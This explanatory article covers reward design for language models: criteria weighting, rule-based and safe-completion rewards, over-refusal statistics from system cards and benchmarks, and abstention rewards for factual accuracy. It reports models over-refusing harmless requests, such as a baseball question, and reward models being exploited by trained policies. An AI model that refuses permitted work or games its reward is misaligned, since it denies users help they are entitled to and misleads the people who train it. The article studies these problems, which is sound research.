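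Compared with training on points, the method raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points for one 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over four datasets. For two other models the differences were −0.2 and 0.1. Each result comes from one training run, so even the 1.7-point gain could be partly luck. The clearer benefit is that the method needs less judging. By choosing the most informative criteria, the researchers skipped about half of them and stayed within 0.1 points of the result from judging every criterion and using ordinary points.

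This approach assumes that all the criteria measure one quality, so that a better answer is more likely to meet every one of them. That may be reasonable for a chemistry explanation, but it fails for the lock question, where more useful instructions are less likely to be safe. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a version that allows for several qualities could handle such trade-offs, but a developer would have to weight those qualities against each other.

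POW3R and DIVA keep the weighted sum but adjust the weights according to how much the verdicts or scores differ between answers to the current prompt. ENCORE gives a rule less weight when its ratings are more spread out. The two approaches are compatible because ENCORE looks at ratings across a whole dataset, while the others look at answers to one prompt. None of the three methods measures how much people care about a criterion.

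### What people ask for and what they reward

The obvious way to find out how much people care about each quality of an AI's answers is to ask them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this approach with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In PRISM, 1,396 people said how important seven attributes were to them, including factuality, safety and helpfulness. They then talked to several models and rated answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100.

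The researchers measured 12 features of each answer's text. Seven were rough stand-ins for the attributes in the survey, such as counts of caution phrases for safety. The other five, including length and refusal language, weren't in the survey. The table shows the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, with the others held constant.

| Feature | In the survey? | Change in rating |
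|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes, for helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Caution and caveat phrases | Yes, for safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association, although nobody had been asked about it. Caution phrases made almost no difference, which suggests that people don't mark answers down for every caveat. But the count of these phrases mixes caution about harm with caution about error, and it didn't correlate with how safe people thought the answers were.

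People who called an attribute important didn't reliably reward the text feature that stood in for it more than other people did. The average effect was 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08. The researchers then replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote each answer. With that measure, people who prioritised an attribute did give higher ratings to models that others found strong on it. So the survey answers were informative, but they didn't reliably predict how much weight people gave to features that a program can count.

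People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but their ranking of the seven attributes had no detectable relationship to that weight. A developer who wants to set a weight on length should therefore ask about length specifically. Similarly, asking "Should the assistant answer this question about doses?" is probably more useful than asking how important safety is from 0 to 100, although the study didn't test such questions.

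When weights are inferred from ratings, one that appears to be on factuality may partly be on length, because participants also perceived longer answers as more factual. Estimating one person's weights is also hard, because participants had a median of only six conversations each. They did differ consistently in how much they rewarded length. But when the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half separately, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of just 0.02.

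Personal information improved predictions very little. A model that used the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of new pairs correctly. The most useful personal information, people's written feedback from other conversations, raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the pooled ratings raised it by 1.11. These results may not hold for newer models or longer histories, but they are a good reason to start with shared weights.

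Neither method can determine how much weight to give harm, because participants rated answers to their own questions, and the person an answer might harm is often someone else.

### Weights that an operator or user chooses

A developer can let someone else supply the weights instead of estimating them. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this without a reward model. Its method, RACO, builds on direct preference optimisation, which uses preference pairs to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. RACO has separate preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the supplied weights determine how strongly each set of labels influences the trained model.

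In one example, the researchers asked for a sexually explicit scene between two adults. A model trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused in one sentence. A model trained with 0.5 also declined to write explicit content but offered a romantic scene focused on character and atmosphere. On a harmless request for advice, both models helped and differed mainly in tone. The researchers selected these individual examples, which illustrate the effect but don't show how consistent it is.

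Training can also distort a chosen weight. When two objectives pull a model in opposite directions, an existing technique adds a correction that protects whichever one is losing out. In the researchers' toy calculation, the correction gave a share of 0.69 to an objective with a stated weight of 0.05. RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at its stated weight, which keeps the effective weight closer to what the operator chose.

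Much of this also applies to reward models. Someone still has to choose an exchange rate between objectives, and changing it can turn a flat refusal into a limited offer of help. Conflict between those objectives can also distort the weights when the training signal is a reward. But a reward model gives developers a score to inspect. Without one, they can't check before training whether refusals score almost as high as good answers, the fault that made OpenAI's model refuse everything.

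RACO trains a separate model for each weight setting, so in practice an operator picks the weight before anyone starts chatting. Other methods train one model that takes the weights as part of its input, which would let users change them at any time. How much freedom users should have depends on the objective. Users can reasonably be allowed to choose how much hedging they want, since they usually bear the consequences of a wrong answer themselves. Caution about harm also protects other people, so a developer has good reason to set a minimum that users can't lower.

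### Learning from ratings and pairs together

All these weights multiply scores, and a model trained to maximise the weighted total can learn to raise it without giving better answers. Zhang and colleagues found that training a reward model on attribute ratings and preference pairs together makes this harder. Their model, SMORM, has one shared network with two outputs. One output learns a single score from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other learns to predict attribute ratings with a squared-error loss. Both losses shape the shared network, so the single score has to rely on features that also help to predict the ratings.

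To test for exploitation, the researchers trained a language model on each reward model's scores, then scored its answers with a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. With an ordinary reward model, the training score kept rising while the larger model's score rose slowly and then fell. With SMORM, both scores kept rising.

They also sampled up to 405 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. With more answers, the winner is more likely to be one the reward model overrates. SMORM's choices kept improving as the number of answers grew, even when the prompts came from a different source than its training data. In that harder setting, a reward model that separated only length from quality did not prevent exploitation.

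Training two separate models and adding their scores was less reliable. When the researchers used the combined scores to pick the best of many answers, the weaker attribute model made the results worse than those of the ordinary reward model. The benefit therefore seems to depend on sharing one network, not just on having more scores to add.

The ranking tests gave similar results. For a small Gemma model trained on 40,000 preference pairs, adding the ratings raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 64.2% to 71.0%, and accuracy on its safety questions from 66.2% to 81.1%. Training on preference pairs also improved the attribute scores. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, their plain average ranked 79.9% of test pairs correctly, up from 66.0% without the preference pairs. An 8-billion-parameter version that used a learned gate instead of the plain average matched ArmoRM's 90.4% with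 about one-sixteenth of the training data.

This is good evidence that ratings and pairs complement each other, but the judge in the exploitation tests was also a reward model, so an answer that both models overrated would have counted as an improvement. In the stronger Mistral model, the ordinary reward model also showed no clear exploitation on prompts from a new source, so the benefit may be smaller for larger models.

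The most convenient version of SMORM uses only the single score, which did about as well in these tests as combining both outputs. But that score has no stated weights to adjust, because the ratings affect it only through the shared network. A developer who wants to change the balance has to use the attribute scores. With HelpSteer2's five attributes, a plain average of the scores would reward verbosity unless the developer first reversed the verbosity scale. No weighting of those five scores would give the developer direct control over caution about harm, because none of them measures it.

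## How is a model trained to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones?

To control how cautious a model is about harm, a developer has to score that caution directly, and the score has to count refusing a harmless request as a fault too. OpenAI has published two ways of doing this. Rule-based rewards, which it developed for GPT-4, check whether an answer is the right type of response to the request. Safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, scores how harmful and how useful the answer itself is.

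### Yes-or-no questions about an answer

Mu and colleagues started with a written policy that sorts requests into categories and assigns each category one of three responses. The model should comply with a harmless request even if the subject is grim, such as summarising a news report about a murder. It should answer a request for malware with a hard refusal, a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. It should give a soft refusal to someone who says they want to die, acknowledging their feelings and encouraging them to seek help without giving any methods.

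The researchers broke the policy into 21 propositions because they found that language models are more accurate when judging one point at a time than when weighing a whole policy at once. Each proposition is a true-or-false statement about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "contains disallowed content".

A language model acting as a grader reads the request and the answer and replies yes or no to each proposition. The reward uses the probability that the grader assigns to "yes", so a slightly preachy refusal might score 0.4 on the proposition that it criticises the user. The researchers tuned the grader's instructions by hand on 518 answers they labelled themselves. The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly on average, and the smallest 43.8%, which is worse than random guessing.

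The proposition "states that it can't help" is desirable in a reply to a request for malware but a fault in a reply to a question about baseball, so each of the three response types has its own weights. The policy's rules also sort answers into five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical and disallowed. The reward uses the probability of each class as well as the propositions, for a total of 20 numbers for a hard refusal.

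### Fitting the weights

The reward is a sum:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is the probability of a proposition or a class, and each w is its weight. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on comparisons that included no unsafe requests, so all the caution about harm has to come from the rules.

To find the weights, the researchers needed answers whose correct order they already knew. They had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 requests. For a request that called for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights to reduce a hinge loss, which for each pair of answers is

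loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. The Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap between the two scores always lowers it.

This example shows a small fit with invented scores. A user asks for malware, and the helpfulness model ranks three answers in the reverse of the correct order. Only two propositions matter, "criticises the user" and "contains disallowed content", and the grader gives each a probability of either 0 or 1 for every answer.

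| Answer | Helpfulness score | Fitted penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Working malware | 2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With both weights at zero, the polite refusal scores 0.2 below the judgmental one, which gives a loss of 1.2. The judgmental refusal scores 0.8 below the malware, for a loss of 1.8, and the polite refusal scores 1.0 below the malware, for a loss of 2.0. A weight of −1.2 on criticising the user puts the polite refusal one point above the judgmental one. The malware's score then has to fall to −1.0, which requires a weight of −3.0 on disallowed content. With these two weights, all three losses are zero.

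Larger penalties would fit the ranking equally well, but the researchers also used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and so discourages penalties larger than the ranking requires. The size of the penalties therefore depends on the helpfulness scores they must outweigh. If the helpfulness model had scored the malware 5.0 instead of 2.0, the weight on disallowed content would have needed to be −6.0.

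With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 requests per category were enough. The researchers could also test the reward before training a language model on it, by counting how often a flawed answer outscored the ideal one. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals and 1.5% for harmless requests. With the smallest, it happened in 5% and 33%. After training, larger graders also led to fewer over-refusals, while safety stayed about the same.

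### How the rules compared with human labels

Mu and colleagues trained three large models with different safety training. The first had only helpfulness data. The second also had human safety labels, after the repair that stopped it from refusing everything. The third had the rule-based reward. Team members then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They labeled 283 of the requests as harmless and 70 as calling for a hard refusal.

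| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed more than half of the unsafe answers and added only about three refusals of harmless requests. The model trained on human labels gave no unsafe answers, but in one example from the paper it refused to discuss the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

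Which model is better depends on how much a developer values safety relative to avoiding over-refusal. The researchers combined the two measures in an F1 score, a kind of average that treats them alike. The rule-based model scored highest at 97.1, compared with 95.8 for the helpfulness-only model and 91.7 for the model trained on human data. But the rule-based model scored 2.7 points lower on safety than the human-data model, and 12.3 points higher on avoiding over-refusal. The human-data model is the better choice if one point of safety is worth more than about four and a half points of over-refusal.

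The safety column probably overstates how safe all three models are. Its standard errors fit an average over more than 300 answers, so it seems to include replies to harmless requests, which are rarely unsafe. A harder test used 790 requests that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged as unsafe, taken from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Automatic grading rated 69% of the helpfulness-only model's answers as safe, compared with 99.8% for the model trained with human data and 96.0% for the one trained with rules. The rules still prevented most of the unsafe answers, but the relative gap between the rules and human data is wider on this test, with about 4% of answers unsafe against 0.2%.

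That automatic grading used some of the same propositions as the training reward, so any blind spot in the grader would affect both. Two other automatic graders gave similar results, at 95% to 96% for the rules and about 99% for human data. The human-data model also reflects only one attempt at human labelling, and better instructions to annotators might have produced fewer refusals.

Some of the strongest evidence for the rules comes from adding them to a reward model that was too cautious. A smaller language model trained with human safety data alone refused about 25% of harmless requests. Adding the rules to that same reward model reduced this to about 8%, though the share of safe answers also fell, from 99.3% to 96.2%. The rules can therefore correct a reward model's balance without new human comparisons.

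### Fitted weights against hand-set ones

Mu and colleagues also tried choosing the weights by hand. They gave ideal answers a weight of 1, acceptable answers with stylistic flaws 1/3, unacceptable and illogical answers −1/3, and disallowed content −1. They trained one model with these weights and another with the weights multiplied by ten.

In the malware example, the polite refusal scores 2.0 with the smaller weights, the judgmental refusal 0.87 and the malware 1.0, so the malware still ranks above the judgmental refusal. Multiplying the weights by ten changes the scores to 11.0, −2.1 and −8.0 respectively. This puts the responses in the right order, but the rules now almost completely outweigh the helpfulness score.

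The table shows the results of the actual experiment, again with the smaller language model. The paper's appendix appears to swap two column headings, so the figures here are labelled to match its text.

| Weights | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
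| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| None (human safety data) | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |

Both hand-set versions were safer than the fitted one but refused more harmless requests, although with the smaller weights these differences were close to the noise level. Multiplying the weights by ten changed safety and over-refusal by less than three points each.

The style of refusals changed far more. Under the smaller weights, an ideal refusal earned only two-thirds of a point more than one with stylistic flaws, which was apparently too little to outweigh differences in the helpfulness score. A bonus ten times as large was enough.

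The paper doesn't explain why the hand-set weights led to more refusals. One possible reason is that they apply only to the five classes, whereas the fit can also give a separate weight to a statement such as "I can't help with that" in reply to a harmless request. A developer willing to accept six points more over-refusal for four points more safety would still choose the hand-set weights multiplied by ten over the fitted ones.

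The mix of requests used in training also matters, as it did at Anthropic. When Mu and colleagues changed only the ratio of requests the model should refuse to those it should answer, they found the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

### When neither answering nor refusing is right

A rule-based reward can score an answer only after the request has been labelled with the type of response it deserves. OpenAI labelled the training requests automatically, and human labels agreed with 85% of the "comply" labels and 90% of the "hard refuse" labels. When a harmless request is mislabelled as one to refuse, the reward encourages the model to refuse it.

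Better labelling can't settle every case, because some requests have no correct label. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* calls requests "dual-use" if they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Its main example is a request for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The person might be preparing a firework display or building a bomb. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to either comply or refuse, gave full specifications when the request was worded like an engineering question, but refused a blunter request for the same figures.

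GPT-5 gave no figures, but it named the relevant safety standards, suggested asking the manufacturer for the data sheet and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier. That advice could help a licensed operator but would be of little use to someone improvising a bomb.

OpenAI also changed the policy on illicit behaviour behind the training. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not detailed instructions. Intent still matters in clear cases. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

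### Why the safe-completion reward favours partial help

Safe-completion training has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model reads the relevant policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. It can answer in full, give limited high-level guidance, or decline and suggest alternatives. The model being trained then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer without seeing the policy.

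In the reinforcement learning stage, two graders score each answer from 0 to 1, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety score is 1 if the answer fully follows the policy, 0 if it violates the policy severely or clearly, and in between for minor or borderline violations. An answer gets a high helpfulness score if it helps well either directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by serving the user's wider goals with useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

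A simplified refusal reward shows how refusal training differs from this. It gives 1 point for the correct choice between complying and refusing, and 0 otherwise. In this example, the firework question has a 70% chance of being labelled "comply". The scores in this table are invented.

| Answer | Average refusal reward | Helpfulness | Safety | Safe-completion reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
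| General principles and where to find the figures | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.30 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Flat refusal | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Under the refusal reward, the model scores highest by giving the full specifications. If the chance of a "comply" label fell below 50%, refusing would score highest. General principles never do, because they match neither label. Under the product, general principles score highest because the reward depends on what the answer contains rather than on a guess about who is asking. Adding something useful to a flat refusal raises the reward, and so does removing dangerous detail from the full specifications.

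In this example, the flat refusal scores slightly below the answer that gives full specifications. If the model produced only those two answers, training would favour the dangerous one. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers the model already sometimes produces, so the supervised stage has to make limited answers and constructive refusals common enough to be reinforced.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores can reward a slight policy violation, even though the paper describes the aim as being as helpful as possible while adhering strictly to the policy. Suppose the model adds a component list to an answer that gave only general principles, raising helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.75 and lowering safety from 1.0 to 0.85. The reward rises from 0.60 to about 0.64. Any extra detail raises the reward if it increases helpfulness by a larger factor than it reduces safety. A developer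 who wants a strict limit has to make sure that the safety grader's score drops sharply at the first violation.

Rewarding indirect helpfulness could also encourage the model to refuse harmless requests. If the grader scores a thoughtful refusal nearly as high as a real answer, the model loses little reward by politely declining one of these requests. The reward prevents this only if the grader recognises that a full answer would have been safe and scores the refusal well below it.

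### What OpenAI's tests found

The most informative experiment in the paper compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One version had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. They had the same architecture and amount of safety training, and the rest of their training data was the same. OpenAI tested both on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each, and used a reasoning model to grade the answers.

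The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe as the other version on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use requests, and on malicious requests they scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

The large gain on malicious requests partly reflects the scoring scale. A flat refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and useful alternatives score 3, so a model that adds a safe suggestion to each refusal will gain a point or two even if the person asking ignores it. The gains on harmless and dual-use requests, which better show whether training reduced needless caution, were small.

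OpenAI also had people compare the answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy and relied on their own judgement.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| More helpful of the two answers | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The remaining 17% of the helpfulness comparisons were ties. The safe-completion version also gave a third fewer answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. When reviewers weighed safety and helpfulness together, they preferred the safe-completion version much more often. The reviewers' judgments are better evidence than the automatic scores because they don't depend on a grader that follows the same policy as the training reward.

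The one setback was on malicious requests in the illicit category, where the safe-completion version was slightly less safe than the refusal version. OpenAI argues that the additional failures were probably less severe. Its severity ratings support this in general, since unsafe answers from the safe-completion version tended to be less harmful. Still, refusing is most clearly right for these requests, and a model that has learned to give useful answers where it can has more chances to include harmful information.

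The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the scores, because the safe-completion version also had different supervised examples and could give limited answers, which refusal training did not teach. The paper doesn't include a test that changes only the formula, replacing the product with a weighted sum. OpenAI also designed the training, chose the requests and ran the tests.

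The paper's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 is even harder to interpret, because GPT-5 also had a different architecture, different training data and greater ability overall. A more capable model might judge danger better even with the old reward. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, and human reviewers found its answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons, against 32% for o3. Among unsafe answers to biology questions, the share with moderate or high potential for harm fell from 42.7% with o3 to 14.7% with GPT-5.

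### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI confirmed in its GPT-5 system card that it had built safe-completions into the models. Its later system cards include results and describe the kinds of data used in safety training, but they don't explain how the reward combines safety with helpfulness. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI still multiplies the two scores.

The biology results are the most useful for following the balance over time. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The cards report the same values for the models they share, so the rows should be comparable.

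| Model | Severe requests, safe answers | Dual-use requests, safe answers | Harmless requests, not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests. GPT-5.5 then cut those refusals by 22 points while losing three points or less on either safety measure, which means that much of GPT-5.4's extra caution had added very little safety. GPT-6 Astra gained more than five points on both safety measures over GPT-5.6 Sol and lost about one point on harmless requests. A model can evidently do much better on one aim while losing little on the other, although the cards don't show which training changes were responsible.

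OpenAI says Astra improved on both safety and over-refusal across its broader tests, and acknowledges the slight rise in over-refusals in biology. The card's main safety measure is the "safe completion rate", which checks only that an answer and any actions follow the policy. A flat refusal would pass, so despite its name the measure doesn't assess helpfulness. The GPT-5.6 card's headline table has the same limitation. OpenAI reports over-refusal separately, so readers need to consider both figures.

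Astra also has a stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. The model therefore gives up more helpfulness for safety with some users than with others. Most people are unaffected by the extra caution, but a researcher whose account OpenAI wrongly flags will have more harmless requests refused.

### Tests from outside

The Astra card includes one outside test of over-refusal, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI's own biology results moved in the same direction, but over-refusal rose by nearly four points in SecureBio's test, compared with one point in OpenAI's. The safeguards can include separate systems that block answers, so the test doesn't measure the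 effect of the reward alone.

Tests across many developers' models suggest that the trade-off is still common. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for safety, security and privacy, found a rank correlation of 0.84 between how safely models handled harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. Few developers seem to have avoided the trade-off, but the correlation doesn't prove that safety requires over-refusal, since a developer can still improve a model on both.

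Over-refusal also varied by topic. Models refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. OpenAI's human comparison of safe-completions used only requests about illicit behaviour, which also made up two-thirds of the requests in its automatic tests. These tests therefore provide the least evidence about the topics where needless refusals seem most common.

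*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of several families of language models, compared the verdicts of two automatic judges. The correlation between them was 0.99 on over-refusal but only 0.36 on whether borderline answers were harmful. A refusal is easy to recognise, but judges can reasonably disagree about how much detail is dangerous. Small differences in safety scores, such as 0.90 against 0.87, are therefore less reliable than similar differences in refusal rates, especially for a method that encourages borderline answers.

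The audit also found that a model can do well on one test of over-refusal and badly on another. Mu and colleagues' large model trained on human safety data, for example, refused about 16% of the harmless requests in OpenAI's internal test but only 4.5% of the alarming-sounding ones in XSTest. In SSP-Bench, XSTest scores had a weak negative correlation with the benchmark's own measure of over-refusal, but the correlation was not statistically significant. A developer could tune a reward until the model passed XSTest, and the model could still refuse many of its users' harmless requests.

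## How should answers be rewarded when the model may be wrong?

A model can follow a safety policy perfectly and still give someone the wrong tax deadline, so caution about error needs a separate reward. The simplest version gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for an error, so one error cancels k correct answers.

If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns an average of

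p − k × (1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when p is above k/(1 + k). This abstention threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. For example, a model with a 70% chance of giving the right deadline earns 0.4 points on average by answering if the penalty is 1. If the penalty is 3, it loses 0.2 points on average and does better to say that it doesn't know.

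The penalty stops working if abstaining is penalized as heavily as an error. When both score −k, answering beats abstaining by p × (1 + k) on average, which is positive unless the model is certain to be wrong. Raising k then only makes guessing more attractive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of language models' guessing to this scoring, because training and tests that count only correct answers treat "I don't know" as a mistake. The paper suggests that tests should state the confidence threshold in their instructions and set the penalty to match, which for a threshold of t is t/(1 − t).

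A developer can also move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, the threshold becomes (a + k)/(1 + k). When k is 1, raising a from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 50% to 75%, which is also the threshold when k is 3 and a is 0.

The grader has to reserve this reward for admissions of ignorance. If "I can't discuss tax" also scores 0, the model can avoid the error penalty by refusing, and it learns to over-refuse from a reward meant to make it cautious about errors.

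Something in the model's internal state has to distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, though the model doesn't have to calculate p. Without such a signal, it earns the most reward by answering every question if its overall accuracy is above the threshold, and abstaining on every question if it is below.

### Making room for a hedge

A hedged answer can also be right or wrong, so it needs a separate reward for each case. Suppose a plain answer earns 1 if right and −4 if wrong, while a hedged answer earns 0.6 if right and −1 if wrong. The table gives the average reward for each choice.

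| Chance of being right | Plain | Hedged | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.50 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 85% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0 |

The hedged answer earns 1.6p − 1 on average, which is above zero when p is above 62.5%. The plain answer earns 5p − 4, which is more than the hedged one earns when p is above about 88%. The model therefore does best to abstain below 62.5%, hedge from there up to about 88%, and answer plainly above that. Without the option to hedge, it would do best to abstain up to 80%, so hedging replaces abstentions between 62.5% and 80% and overconfident plain answers between 80% and about 88%.

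This works because hedging keeps 60% of the reward for being right but only a quarter of the penalty for being wrong. If the hedged rewards were exactly half the plain ones, at 0.5 and −2, the hedged average would be half the plain average at every value of p. Abstaining would then be best below 80%, where both averages are negative, and the plain answer would be best above 80%, where both are positive. At exactly 80% all three choices would earn 0, so hedging would never be strictly best and the model would have no reason to hedge.

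A flat penalty on hedged wording is even worse, because an answer then always scores higher without the hedge. Reward models seem to learn this kind of penalty from preference pairs.

### Why rankings can't set the threshold

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023 that models need reinforcement learning to become truthful. The Decoder reports his explanation of why imitating correct answers isn't enough. Suppose a training example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the correct answer, "Solo". If the model learned about the film in pretraining, it practises answering from what it knows, but otherwise it practises producing a title without any basis. The person who writes the example usually can't tell whether the model knows the answer.

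Examples can show a model how to express doubt, but Schulman thought they couldn't teach it when to. He thought reinforcement learning could, since models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. But the reward model OpenAI was using predicted which of two answers people would prefer and gave no useful signal of how much better the preferred answer was, which he saw as a weakness.

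Annotators who know the facts would usually rank a correct answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a false answer. That ranking fits an error penalty of 0.1 as well as one of 100, and the formula gives a threshold of 9% for the first and 99% for the second. The distances between Bradley–Terry scores don't measure how much damage an error does, so someone has to set the penalty separately.

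In a note from the same month, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) expanded on Schulman's argument. He suggested very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for errors. He warned that a model might overuse "I don't know", or might never say it during training, leaving no abstentions to reward. He proposed starting with some supervised examples of abstention. Later experiments ran into both problems.

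### Two rewards or three

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two rewards in *TruthRL*. The two-valued reward gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The three-valued reward gives 0 for abstention instead, so answering has the higher expected reward only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested the models on CRAG and three other sets.

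The table shows Llama's results on CRAG, in percentages, when the model could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

Imitation increased errors, as expected from Schulman's argument. The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers and nearly eliminated abstention. The three-valued reward was 3.7 points less accurate than the two-valued one but halved the errors, so it is the better choice if an error does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

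The model trained with three values also abstained mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with two values was wrong nearly every time. Even without documents, training with three values reduced Qwen's correct answers only modestly, from 22.7% to 18.6% averaged over all four tests, while its errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

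Comparing each reward with the group average enforces the 50% threshold, because abstention becomes more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Suppose eight samples include two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. Their average reward is −0.375, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. If five are correct and two wrong, the average is 0.375 and the abstention becomes less likely.

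Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining. The last two columns of the next table show scores equal to the percentage of correct answers minus either one or three times the percentage of errors.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
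| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But their main measure of truthfulness is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. This is the average of the three-valued reward, so it favours a model trained on that reward. If each wrong answer loses three points instead of one, a reward of 0.5 does best, as expected from the 75% threshold. The right reward for abstaining therefore depends on how serious errors are.

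They also tried labelling questions in advance. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct, and rewarded abstention on those questions. This improved results with the two-valued reward but made them slightly worse with the three-valued one. Their explanation is that the labels stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training.

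### When the model abstains on everything

A three-valued reward can also make a model abstain too often. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions. With the fixed three-valued reward, abstention rose rapidly in the first steps and accuracy fell. The effect was worst with a batch size of 64, where the model soon abstained on every question. Once that happens, all the samples for a question get the same reward, so training can't correct the problem. Accuracy fell less with larger batches.

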